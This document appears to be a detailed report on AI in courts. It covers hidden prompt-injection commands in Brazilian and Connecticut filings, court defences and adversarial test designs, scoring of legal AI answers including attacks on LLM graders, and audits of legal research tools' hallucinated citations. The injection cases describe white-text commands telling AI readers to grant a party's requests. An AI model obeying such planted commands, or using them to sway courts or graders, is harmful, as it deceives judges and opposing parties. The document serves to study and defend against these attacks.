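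The next case, in Bahia, is better documented because the appeal court's ruling is available. A lawyer for a motorcycle courier filed an appeal dated 6 May, six days before the Pará judgment. It ended with a sentence hidden in white type below his signature, ordering that all its requests be granted. The Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região's *Processo nº 0000906-32.2025.5.05.0007*, decided in June or early July, explains how the court found the sentence. Galileu raised an alert for "anomalous imperative behaviour" and highlighted the sentence's last two words. Staff pasted the text into Microsoft Word, which revealed the rest, and the court's technology department confirmed the finding.

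The court fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim for litigating in bad faith, and R$30,000 for an offence against the dignity of justice. It reasoned that he had tried to deceive the court's support system with text that neither the judge nor the other party could see. The reporting judge, Léa Nunes, wanted to fine the courier as well, but two colleagues outvoted her on the ground that he had taken no part in the deception. The court also referred the lawyer to the bar association, the federal police and federal prosecutors.

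It then ignored the command and decided the appeal on the evidence. The appeal judges found the employer's witness biased and, mainly for that reason, awarded the courier overtime pay that the lower court had refused him.

According to the ruling, other Brazilian courts, including the Superior Court of Justice, had also detected hidden commands. In June, the bar association in the state of Rondônia suspended a lawyer under investigation over a hidden command before the court had formally notified the association (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026).

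### The Connecticut case

In the United States, Matthew Elliott was suing a weight-loss surgery company, the New York Bariatric Group, in the Connecticut Superior Court without a lawyer. In late July 2026 he filed documents containing instructions in tiny white text for any AI system reading them to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling by a clerk as an error. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text after noticing unusual white space while reviewing the filings on paper.

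Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision of 6 August at length. Spader wrote that his court does not use AI to review filings, so the command had no effect on any ruling. He did use AI in preparing this decision, with Google's Gemini translating a Brazilian ruling on prompt injection and Westlaw's AI features helping him check his authorities.

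Elliott said he had been auditing the court, because orders containing only the word "denied" made him doubt that anyone was reading his filings. Spader didn't believe him, partly because Elliott kept hiding text after the court warned him. The later messages were jokes and a link to a video. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports Elliott's defence of the audit, which was that either no AI would read the text and nobody would find it, or an AI would read it and reveal its presence. A human reader found the text, a possibility his argument didn't cover.

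Spader compared the hidden text to a private conversation with the judge, which is improper because the other side can't answer it. Connecticut's court rules require people who use AI to verify its output, but he pointed out that such a rule doesn't cover someone who manipulates its input. He therefore relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its proceedings.

The sanction was mild. Elliott could continue his case but had to file on paper. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes injections as inherently digital and the paper requirement as a way to prevent more of them. Elliott told 404 Media that faint text on a printed page could still end up in the court's files once a clerk scanned it. That could happen if the scanner and text-recognition software pick up marks that a reader would overlook.

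### Defences at the document stage

On 9 June 2026, Brazil's Conselho Nacional de Justiça approved advice to all the courts it supervises about hidden commands. Its *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026) distinguishes attacks that extract secrets from those that change a system's behaviour. Filtering the system's output can stop many attempts to extract secrets, because software can search an answer for passwords or confidential names. Filtering is much less useful against changes in behaviour. A summary can look impartial even though a hidden command made the model leave out one side's best argument, and no list of forbidden words would catch the omission.

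For this reason, the council wants courts to start with the document, before the model sees it. It recommends separate software that does the following:

1. It extracts the text and keeps a record of how each piece appears on the page, including its size, colour, contrast, position and layer.
2. It separates what a person would normally see from anything suspicious, such as tiny type, white text or words outside the visible page.
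3. It sends only the visible text to the model, labelled as untrusted material.
4. It stores the suspicious text, with its location and the reason for removing it, so that a person can examine it.

The last step matters because a hidden command may be evidence of misconduct. If the software had silently deleted the sentence in the Bahia appeal, the model would have been just as safe, but nobody would have known to investigate the lawyer.

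The council also recommends limiting what the model can write. A summary tool would fill in fixed fields, such as the main facts, the requests and the disputed points, and cite the page that supports each entry. If it produced the language of a judgment, a filter would block the output or send it to a person. These measures make manipulation easier to notice, but the council accepts that they don't rule it out.

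Separating visible from invisible text does not stop an attacker who writes in visible text. A command in ordinary type, deep in a long annex, would pass as visible text, and so would a false statement of law. The system depends on the model's ability to treat the document as material and not as instructions to resist the command, and on a check against the official source to catch the false statement.

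Brazilian authorities disagree on how much a judge's own care can achieve. CIJMG (2026), a research centre of the courts of Minas Gerais, calls the judge's conduct the most effective barrier against manipulation. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça considers human supervision essential but insufficient. It warns that review can become a formality in courts with heavy caseloads unless the system marks suspicious passages and identifies its sources. The council's position is more convincing. In Bahia, staff looked for hidden text because the software had raised an alert, and a judge reading only an AI summary would not have seen the white space in the original document.

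In July 2026, the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre's *Nota Técnica* (2026) endorsed the centre's position and adopted a security protocol from a federal appeals court. Individual lawyers can take simpler precautions. Alston Privacy suggests pasting the text of a PDF into a plain text editor before giving the file to an AI tool, and comparing the tool's output with the original.

These documents recommend defences, but none reports how well they work. The cases in which Galileu raised an alert show that it can detect white text, but not how often it does.

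### Measuring how often hidden commands succeed

Court cases don't show how many hidden commands litigants tried or how many worked, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. If courts caught 20 hidden commands in a year, that could be most of 25 attempts or 1% of 2,000, and the rulings would look the same. The attempts that courts catch are also likely to be the clumsier ones.

The attempts that were caught also don't show what would have happened if they had gone unnoticed. In Connecticut, no AI tool read the filing for the court. In Bahia, the court disregarded the hidden command before deciding the case. The courier won part of his appeal on the evidence, so if nobody had found the command before the ruling, an observer who learned of it later might have concluded that it worked.

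404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against him and, when asked about hidden commands, replied that it had noticed one and ignored it. This was a single test, and the journalists didn't report trying the same motion without the hidden text. The clerk had already refused Elliott's request, so ChatGPT may have rejected the motion because it was weak.

To obtain a real rate, a court would have to attack its own system under controlled conditions. It could use filings from cases it has already decided, so that no litigant is at risk:

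1. The testers make three copies of each filing. One is unchanged, one contains harmless hidden text, and one contains a hidden command. The harmless version shows whether hidden text disturbs the system even when it contains no order.
2. They put every copy through the whole system, starting with the file upload, and repeat each run several times.
3. They record whether the system raises an alert and, separately, whether its draft changes.
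4. Lawyers who don't know which copy produced which draft compare them. They look for missing arguments, a shift in emphasis or a different recommendation.

The alert and the draft need separate scores. Suppose a system flags 180 of 200 filings that contain hidden commands, and the draft shifts in the attacker's favour in five of the other 20. The attack succeeds in 2.5% of all attempts (5/200), but in 25% of those the alert misses (5/20). If someone finds a way of hiding text that the alert always misses, the overall rate could rise towards 25%.

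A short test with one kind of white text would not reveal this. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça warns that very brief tests can create a false sense of security, and recommends periodic tests in which the testers adapt their attacks to the defences. Its list of things to try includes low-contrast text, file metadata, comments, overlapping objects, images that mislead text recognition, and malicious material in the databases a system searches. It also wants the national register of court AI systems to record each system's history of adversarial tests.

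The court would also have to count false alarms on honest filings. Searchable scans normally contain an invisible text layer, so a system that flagged all hidden text would flag many innocent documents. Even at a 1% false alarm rate, staff would have 1,000 files to check for every 100,000 honest filings, and they may stop looking closely after finding nothing wrong in file after file.

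## How answers are scored, and how scoring goes wrong

Suppose a model tells someone who lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs that they have 60 days to appeal. The answer is right, but the case it cites, though real, says nothing about deadlines. The answer would get full marks on a multiple-choice test and would pass a check that the case exists. A lawyer who read the case would reject the citation, and a language model acting as grader might accept or reject it. A test's reported error rate therefore depends partly on who or what grades the answers.

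### Exact match

In an exact-match test, a program compares the model's choice with a stored answer. CIVI, a set of questions about government rules, works this way. Marking takes almost no effort, so a tester can use thousands of altered questions. Most of the effort goes into writing questions that have one undisputed answer.

Scoring only the model's choice ignores everything else it writes, including invented authorities, missing conditions and bad reasoning. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German law, tested 12 models on 531 short questions and scored the yes-or-no decision separately from the explanation. The models got between 69% and 83% of the decisions right, though always answering yes would have scored 52%. In rare cases, a model reached the right decision by misapplying the law to the facts, or the wrong decision after applying it soundly, and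 the yes-or-no score could not reveal these mismatches.

### Checking claims against sources

A tester can instead check each claim in an answer against a source. For citations, the easiest check is to look up the case in a database. This catches invented cases but misses real ones cited for something they do not hold. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) describes an AI research report that cited a genuine Chinese appeal judgment for the view that a clause in a family property arrangement was a gift contract. The court had not held this. "Gift contract dispute" was only the label for the type of case, and one of the parties had argued that the clause was a gift.

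Someone has to read the judgment to catch this. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI could do it. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs and planted errors in half of them: non-existent citations, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. They added 300 model-written statements of holdings. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors, including 83.2% of the misrepresented cases but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. It took about 15 steps per excerpt, and some of the material it needed was not freely available.

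GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 55.0%. This implies that about 41% of its flags were counted as correct. A few of the flags counted as wrong may have caught lawyers' own mistakes. The same system found several citation errors in briefs filed with state supreme courts before lawyers used language models.

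Wrong page numbers are hard to detect because the wrong page of the right case often discusses the right topic. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations and asked 14 model configurations whether the source supported the claim. The models flagged 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they flagged 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Telling the models to verify support on the cited page helped, but it also made them reject more valid citations. Some of the misses may not be errors, since a different page can support the same claim. In a small sample, legal analysts agreed with the test's labels 84–88% of the time.

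Even a perfect check of every claim would miss an omission, as in the Child Benefit example.

### Expert marking and CourtReasoner

Lawyers can catch all of these errors, but their time is expensive. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, spent about four attorney-hours on each of 413 questions about US law, or roughly 1,650 hours in total, before anyone marked an answer. For each question, the attorneys also listed the requirements a correct answer must meet, about nine on average.

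The way a tester combines marks can change the result as much as the marks themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available marks on this benchmark, but it met every requirement, with every cited source verified, on only 42.9% of the questions. The stricter figure is the better guide for a lawyer, because a missing exception can reverse the advice.

*CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) used experts to mark language models on a harder task, writing the full reasoning section of a US court opinion. Lawyers and paralegals worked about 300 hours for at least $40–50 an hour, so the 292 marked outputs cost at least $12,000.

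The researchers started from 50 published opinions. Each model received the legal question, the background and facts, and the side it had to support, and could search for precedents. GPT-4o Deep Research, an OpenAI research agent, had to argue for both the side that won in court and the side that lost. Arguing for the losing side tests whether a model can build a legal argument when it can't just agree with the published decision.

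In other runs, the annotators ranked the facts by importance, deleted one and asked the model for a new argument that reached the court's result without it. The more important the deleted fact, the more the argument should change. The instructions also banned citing the original case, which the models could have found online.

The experts marked each output in three layers:

1. They asked whether each cited precedent was relevant. If it was not, they went no further with that citation.
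2. They checked whether the model had identified the conditions of the rule in the precedent.
3. They checked whether the argument showed that the facts met those conditions.

More than 60% of the outputs contained invalid arguments, and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations. The outputs averaged between about 1,000 and 5,000 words depending on the system, so the share of individual arguments that failed could be much lower. The experts commented on misstated facts or holdings (24%), quotations without a citation (24%) and circular reasoning (20%) far more often than on wrong citations (4%). A tester who only looked up the citations would have missed most of these problems.

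GPT-4o did worse when it argued for the losing side. Its average score for citation relevance fell from 3.33 to 2.42 out of 4, and for argument validity from 3.08 to 2.25. Part of the drop may be because the losing sides had weaker cases. The sample is also smaller than it seems. The paper lists 50 outputs for the losing side, but its percentages, such as 17% and 33%, can't be shares of 50 and would fit a sample of 12.

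The results from deleting facts are harder to interpret. GPT-4o's score for argument validity fell from 3.08 to 2.65 without the most important fact and to 2.69 without the least important one. If the missing fact had caused the decline, the gap between these two scores should have been larger. The extra instructions in these runs may explain much of the drop.

### When experts disagree

Two experts marking the same *CourtReasoner* outputs agreed on whether an argument was valid 67% to 89% of the time, depending on the system and setting. Marks for whole essays can differ more. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average. In Nagl and colleagues' own study, three reviewers who marked the same answer without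 seeing one another's scores were on average 23.9 points apart out of 100.

Some of this disagreement comes from vague criteria, which testers can make more specific. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test of Chinese legal consultations, two experts agreed on 95.3% of narrow judgments, such as what verdict a model had given. But specific criteria don't always produce agreement. The attorneys in *Legal Research Bench* agreed on only 83.4% of individual requirements, even though every question in the benchmark has an objectively correct answer.

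Other disagreements are about the law itself, and better criteria can't remove them. As Han and colleagues point out, experts often disagree about the disputes that reach court. A test that accepts only the majority's conclusion would penalise a model for reaching the same conclusion as a dissenting judge. Leaving these questions out avoids the problem, but then the score doesn't measure how the system handles unsettled law.

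Nagl and colleagues instead treat legal grading as a range of plausible expert marks. Several experts mark each answer, and the tester checks whether a new grader's marks differ from the experts' by more than the experts differ among themselves. Averaging several experts' marks also gives a much steadier score than one person's mark. Using several experts multiplies the marking work, so the method suits a sample better than a test with thousands of answers.

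An open question can still have wrong answers. A brief that relies on an invented case or a repealed statute is defective whichever side it supports. A tester can give an exact count of those errors and score the quality of the argument separately, as a range.

### How closely LLM graders match people

An LLM grader reads the question and the answer, usually with a reference answer or a list of requirements, and returns a mark. This makes large tests with free-text answers practical, which is why *AdversaRiskQA* used one. The Government Digital Service mixes scoring methods for GOV.UK Chat. An LLM grader can have the same weaknesses as the model it marks, such as accepting a citation because the topic looks right.

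Raw agreement with people can make a grader look better than it is. In *Legal Research Bench*, a majority of attorneys passed 67.7% of the requirements in a sample of answers, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with the majority 67.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

The table compares kappa across six studies, including three not mentioned so far. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests questions about statutes, *AppellateGen* (2026) tests the writing of appeal judgments, and *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) concerns decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The kappa for *Beyond Case Law* is derived from its published percentages.

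| Study | What the grader decided | Kappa with human markers |
|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | Narrow points about a consultation | 0.85 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Right or wrong, given an official answer | 0.74 |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Whether an answer met one listed requirement | 0.72 |
| Nagl and colleagues | Pass or fail for a whole exam answer | 0.60 |
| *AppellateGen* | Category of the predicted outcome | 0.45 |
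| *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* | Whether selected passages explain a decision | Mostly 0.2–0.4 |

The studies used different models and tasks, but agreement was generally higher when people had already reduced the legal question to a narrow check. In *Legal Research Bench*, the grader, GPT-5.4, agreed with the majority view of three attorneys more than the attorneys agreed with one another (0.64). This comparison favours the grader, because the majority view is steadier than any one attorney's view.

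Han and colleagues gave five models a much harder grading task, marking the *CourtReasoner* outputs with the experts' three-layer rubric. When GPT-4o argued for the losing side, Claude 3.7's marks for argument validity had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experts'. On GPT-4o's ordinary outputs, the correlation was zero. For another system's citations it was −0.56, so Claude tended to give higher marks to outputs that the experts marked lower. Some settings had only about ten outputs, so chance explains part of this variation. But no grader was reliable across all the settings, so a buyer should be wary of a single LLM-generated score for "legal reasoning".

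Graders may also be worse at marking AI-written answers, the kind most tests contain. In *BenGER*, the main grader's marks correlated with the reviewers' marks at 0.76 on answers people wrote or co-wrote, and at 0.64 on answers written by models alone.

### Correcting a reported error rate

Even a fairly good grader can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong, and the grader catches 80% of wrong answers but wrongly flags 10% of right ones. In 1,000 answers, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. The reported error rate is 13.5%, and most of the flagged answers are right.

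The grader in *Legal Research Bench* had error rates close to those in this example. It caught about 83% of the failures that the attorneys found and wrongly failed about 10% of the answers they passed. In *Beyond Case Law*, the grader marked 37.9% of GPT-4o's answers wrong, while people marked 28.0% wrong. That grader tended to reject correct answers that lacked detail.

A tester who knows how often the grader errs can correct the result. The reported error rate is *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and solving for *p* gives

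*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

where

- *p* is the true error rate,
- *q* is the share of all answers that the grader marks wrong,
- *s* is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong, and
- *f* is the share of right answers that it marks wrong.

In the example, (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) gives 0.05, the true rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the same correction, written for accuracy instead of error. They credit it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

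To use the formula, the tester needs a sample of answers that people and the grader have both marked. It must contain enough wrong answers to estimate *s* and enough right ones to estimate *f*. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human-marked answers give a 95% interval less than ten percentage points wide. That is still too wide to be useful when the error rate is around 5%.

The correction is very sensitive to *f* when errors are rare. If the tester estimates *f* at 12% instead of 10%, the corrected error rate drops from 5% to 2.2%. With 100 right answers in the sample, the margin of error on *f* is about six points either way. Estimating the corrected rate to within two points would take about 1,500 right answers, even if *s* were known exactly. If it needs that many, an agency might do better to have people mark a random sample instead of using the grader.

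Using one system's values of *s* and *f* to correct another system's score is also risky. Suppose a second chatbot has a true error rate of 4%, but the grader wrongly flags 14% of its right answers because of their style. Corrected with the first chatbot's 10%, its error rate comes out at 9.5%, so the better chatbot looks almost twice as bad as the first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data on biology questions. For one grader, the difference *s* − *f* was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. A small difference makes the correction unstable, because the formula divides by it.

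Adversarial tests have the same problem, because an attack can change the style of the answers as well as their accuracy. Even an attack that has no effect can appear to work. Suppose the chatbot in the first example gets the same 95% of questions right before and during the attack, and the grader's mistakes on the two sets of answers are independent. The grader will then mark as wrong about 11% of the answers it had previously marked right, and the tester will report this as the attack's success rate. Having people check the answers whose marks changed would remove most of this error with modest effort.

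### Attacks on the grader

Hidden commands can reach a grader too, for example when a court tool's summary repeats a command hidden in a filing. A company that knows which grader a buyer uses could also tune its product to score well with that grader.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attack techniques and compared 10 grader models. The tasks included translation, summarisation, computer code and general knowledge. Law appeared only as one of 14 subjects in a set of 134 multiple-choice questions. None of the graders resisted every attack, and models built for step-by-step reasoning were not consistently safer. The wording of the grader's instructions made a large difference. Graders were generally easier to manipulate on summaries than on mathematics or factual questions, so a grader marking a case summary may be more vulnerable than one checking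 a filing deadline.

The researchers also tested eight defences, and none was best on every measure. The one that blocked the most attacks also badly disrupted the scoring of honest answers.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies selected from 863. It reports that, besides tampering with the answers being marked, an attacker can plant false examples in a grader's training data, or make small changes to the marking instructions that shift the grader's preferences while it still does well on standard checks. In one of the studies, a committee of seven different models was much harder to manipulate than a single grader.

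Both papers report that a grader is harder to manipulate when it compares two answers than when it scores one. The review attributes this finding to a 2024 study in which Raina and colleagues added short phrases to texts to raise their scores. In a comparison, one fixed phrase has to make the grader choose whichever answer it is attached to, whether that answer comes first or second.

Having the grader compare two answers gives only partial protection. The strongest attack that Li and colleagues tested raised the scores of deliberately poor translations about 95% of the time. When the grader compared a poor translation with a good one, it failed to choose the good one about 51% of the time, no better than chance. The gap between the two figures exaggerates the benefit of comparison, because the first test counted any unjustified rise in score as a successful attack, while the second required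 a wrong choice.

Comparing the answers of two research tools can help a court choose between them, but it can't show how often either one is wrong. The better of two answers about an appeal deadline may still give the wrong date.

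## Tests of legal research tools and their citations

Law firms, courts and agencies often buy research tools that combine a language model with retrieval from a database of statutes and cases, instead of using a language model directly. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both launched such tools in late 2023 and advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. Buyers can't see how the tools choose their sources, so they depend on independent tests to check those claims.

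### Four ways a citation can fail

The cited case may not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers relied on ChatGPT and cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. Looking up the citation usually exposes an invented case, but sometimes the citation belongs to a real, unrelated case, so the search still returns a result. Legal databases can also contain invented cases. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both copied its full text into their databases, with links to other invented cases, and removed it within a few days.

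The case may be real but the quotation invented. To catch this, a reader has to search the opinion for the quoted words.

A tool may also cite a real case that does not support its claim. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Westlaw's tool, which cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the view that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite, and only someone who read the decision would notice the error.

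Lastly, a later court may have overruled the authority. Legal databases mark overruled cases with a warning, but the warning applies to the case and not to the statement that relies on it. Asked about abortion law, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. It cited a case that was still good law and carried a positive symbol, but the answer relied on that case's description of an overruled decision. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case at all. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool was built to hide citations with a warning, which would make it harder to check the claims most likely to be false.

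*Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, a post on the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, describes *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a 2026 appeal in which two lawyers filed more than 24 fake citations. They also cited sources that did not contain the quoted words or did not support the point.

### The Stanford audit of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, ran the first systematic test of AI legal research tools in spring 2024. The products have changed since then, so the error rates from that test describe only the earlier versions.

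The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them on 22 March 2024, before testing began. This prevented them from choosing questions afterwards because a tool had failed them. The set contained:

- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree
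- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise, including one about the idea that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels

The researchers pasted each question into Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The last is a Thomson Reuters tool that searches guidance written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they asked GPT-4, which had no documents to search.

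People with legal training scored every reply. An accurate reply was correct and cited sources that supported it. An incomplete reply refused to answer or gave no source for its key claims. A hallucinated reply contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim, so a true answer that cited the wrong case counted as a hallucination. Partly correct answers could still count as accurate, so the scores mostly do not reflect omissions. Another scorer independently labelled 48 replies and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77).

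| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate in the last column is about as low as that of Lexis+ AI, mainly because it so often gave no complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, about the same share as for Westlaw's tool (44%) and about twice the share for Lexis+ AI (21%).

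Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more room for errors, and a single error was enough for the whole answer to count as a hallucination. If errors occur evenly throughout the text, the Lexis+ AI hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26% if its answers were as long as Westlaw's, so length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools.

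The tools failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. Westlaw's tool more often found relevant material but misread it, an error that a better search engine would do little to prevent. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. In one answer, it presented a statement by the defendant, the company behind the game *Second Life*, as the court's view.

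The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, but there were only 22 of them, and a reply that mentioned finding no relevant sources also counted as correct. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of these questions. Each question started a new conversation, so the audit didn't test whether a tool would keep a correct answer after the user objected.

The vendors' claims depended partly on a narrow meaning of "hallucination". LexisNexis promised that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, which is true in the sense that the links lead to real documents. But when Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. After the testing, LexisNexis released a second version of the tool. The company said its promise was "not perfection", only linked citations free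 of hallucinations.

Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, so the first published results covered only its Practical Law tool. The company granted access after that release, and the researchers put the same questions to AI-Assisted Research in late May 2024. It had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

Magesh and colleagues wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as the advertising suggested. An error in one of every six answers shows that it had not, even if the questions were harder than ordinary legal research, as a vendor could object. The researchers accept that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in practice.

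### Surveying the law of fifty states

LaborBench, a newer test, is based on work that government lawyers do by hand. Each year, the US Department of Labor publishes a comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws, which about half a dozen lawyers spend about six months updating. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the 2023 edition into a set of questions about individual states, such as whether people can have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

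Hariri and Ho gave five general-purpose models an ordinary retrieval system, and the best answered 68% of the questions correctly. In one case, Google's Gemini correctly found a threshold of 20 days in Colorado's definition of an employer but misread almost identical wording in the federal law as 20 weeks.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, used 1,647 yes-or-no questions to test the Westlaw and Lexis tools that the companies advertise for fifty-state surveys. They also tested the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which some of the same researchers had developed. STARA works in four steps:

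1. It splits a state's code into provisions and records where each one sits in the code's structure.
2. It adds the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions that a reader would need to understand each provision.
3. A keyword filter removes provisions that are unlikely to be relevant.
4. A language model decides whether each remaining provision meets the user's criteria, and the system cites those that do.

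In the table, precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of true "yes" answers that it found. F1 combines the two. The first row shows the results Afane and colleagues report for the best retrieval system from the earlier study.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% | 67% |
| Westlaw | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |
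| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| STARA, after corrections | 92% | 94% | 89% | 91% |

The two commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, for example by treating a law on deducting child support from benefits as authority to recover overpaid food stamps. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions it should have found. A lawyer checking Westlaw's list would waste time on irrelevant statutes but would see most of the relevant ones, while a lawyer using Lexis+ AI would have no sign that anything was missing.

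Afane and colleagues report that both commercial tools had a lower F1 score than a program that answers "yes" to everything. This is doubtful for Westlaw, because the paper gives two scores for that program, 67% and 73%, and neither fits the rest of its results. The uncorrected scores in the table all imply that the right answer, according to the department's survey, was "yes" about 42% of the time, which would give the program an F1 of 59%. Westlaw's tool scored higher, at 64%, but it was right 58% of the time, the same as a program that always answers "no" would be.

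Some of Westlaw's errors may be due to its limit of 300 characters per question, which forced the researchers to cut most of the explanation that the other systems received. Customers have the same limit, so this is still a fair test of the product. Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters, but it changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw's tool consistently answered "yes" to all 24 both times, but seven of those answers were wrong.

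The test also exposed errors in the department's survey. STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that the survey contradicted. The researchers checked them against the state codes and found that STARA was right in 135 cases, so the official reference answer was wrong for at least 8% of the questions. For example, the survey listed 10 states with programmes or laws that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business, and STARA found five more. The survey most often omitted circumstances in which a state may let people keep overpaid benefits. For California, it listed only financial hardship, but the statute also allows a waiver when repayment would be unfair or when the employer caused the overpayment. Someone who relied on the survey might repay money unnecessarily.

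Many of STARA's remaining errors involved expired rules that still appear in the codes, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. Citing an expired rule is like citing an overruled case. The questions didn't specify whether such rules should count, so it is debatable whether some of these were errors.

The researchers corrected only STARA's results, so its corrected score of 92% is not comparable with the commercial tools' 64% and 58%. Its uncorrected score of 83% is a fairer comparison. The gap is still large, though it comes from one area of law and from a team testing its own system. In a sample of three questions, five of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were right, as were three of eight from Lexis+ AI. A full correction could also lower the Lexis+ AI score, because its wrong "no" currently counts as right wherever the department missed the same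 provision. STARA is also slower, taking about 50 minutes to survey fifty states on one question, while the vendors advertise surveys in minutes.

### False citations in court

Court decisions provide evidence from actual use. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. In the United States, about 60% of the cases up to June involved people without a lawyer.

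Courts can't count on opposing lawyers to check each other's citations, even though the lawyers have a strong reason to do so. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case over a lawyer's fees, both sides filed citations that AI had invented. Judge Sharion Aycock told them in December 2025 that she had serious concerns, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*. On 8 June 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the case. She also barred two of them from her district for two years and imposed fines totalling $8,000, as Mealey's' *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026) reports.

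Stephen Aarons, a lawyer appealing his client's murder conviction in New Mexico, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and asked for a summary. His brief then described testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Software that checks citations would not have caught the invented testimony, because that required comparing the brief with the trial record.

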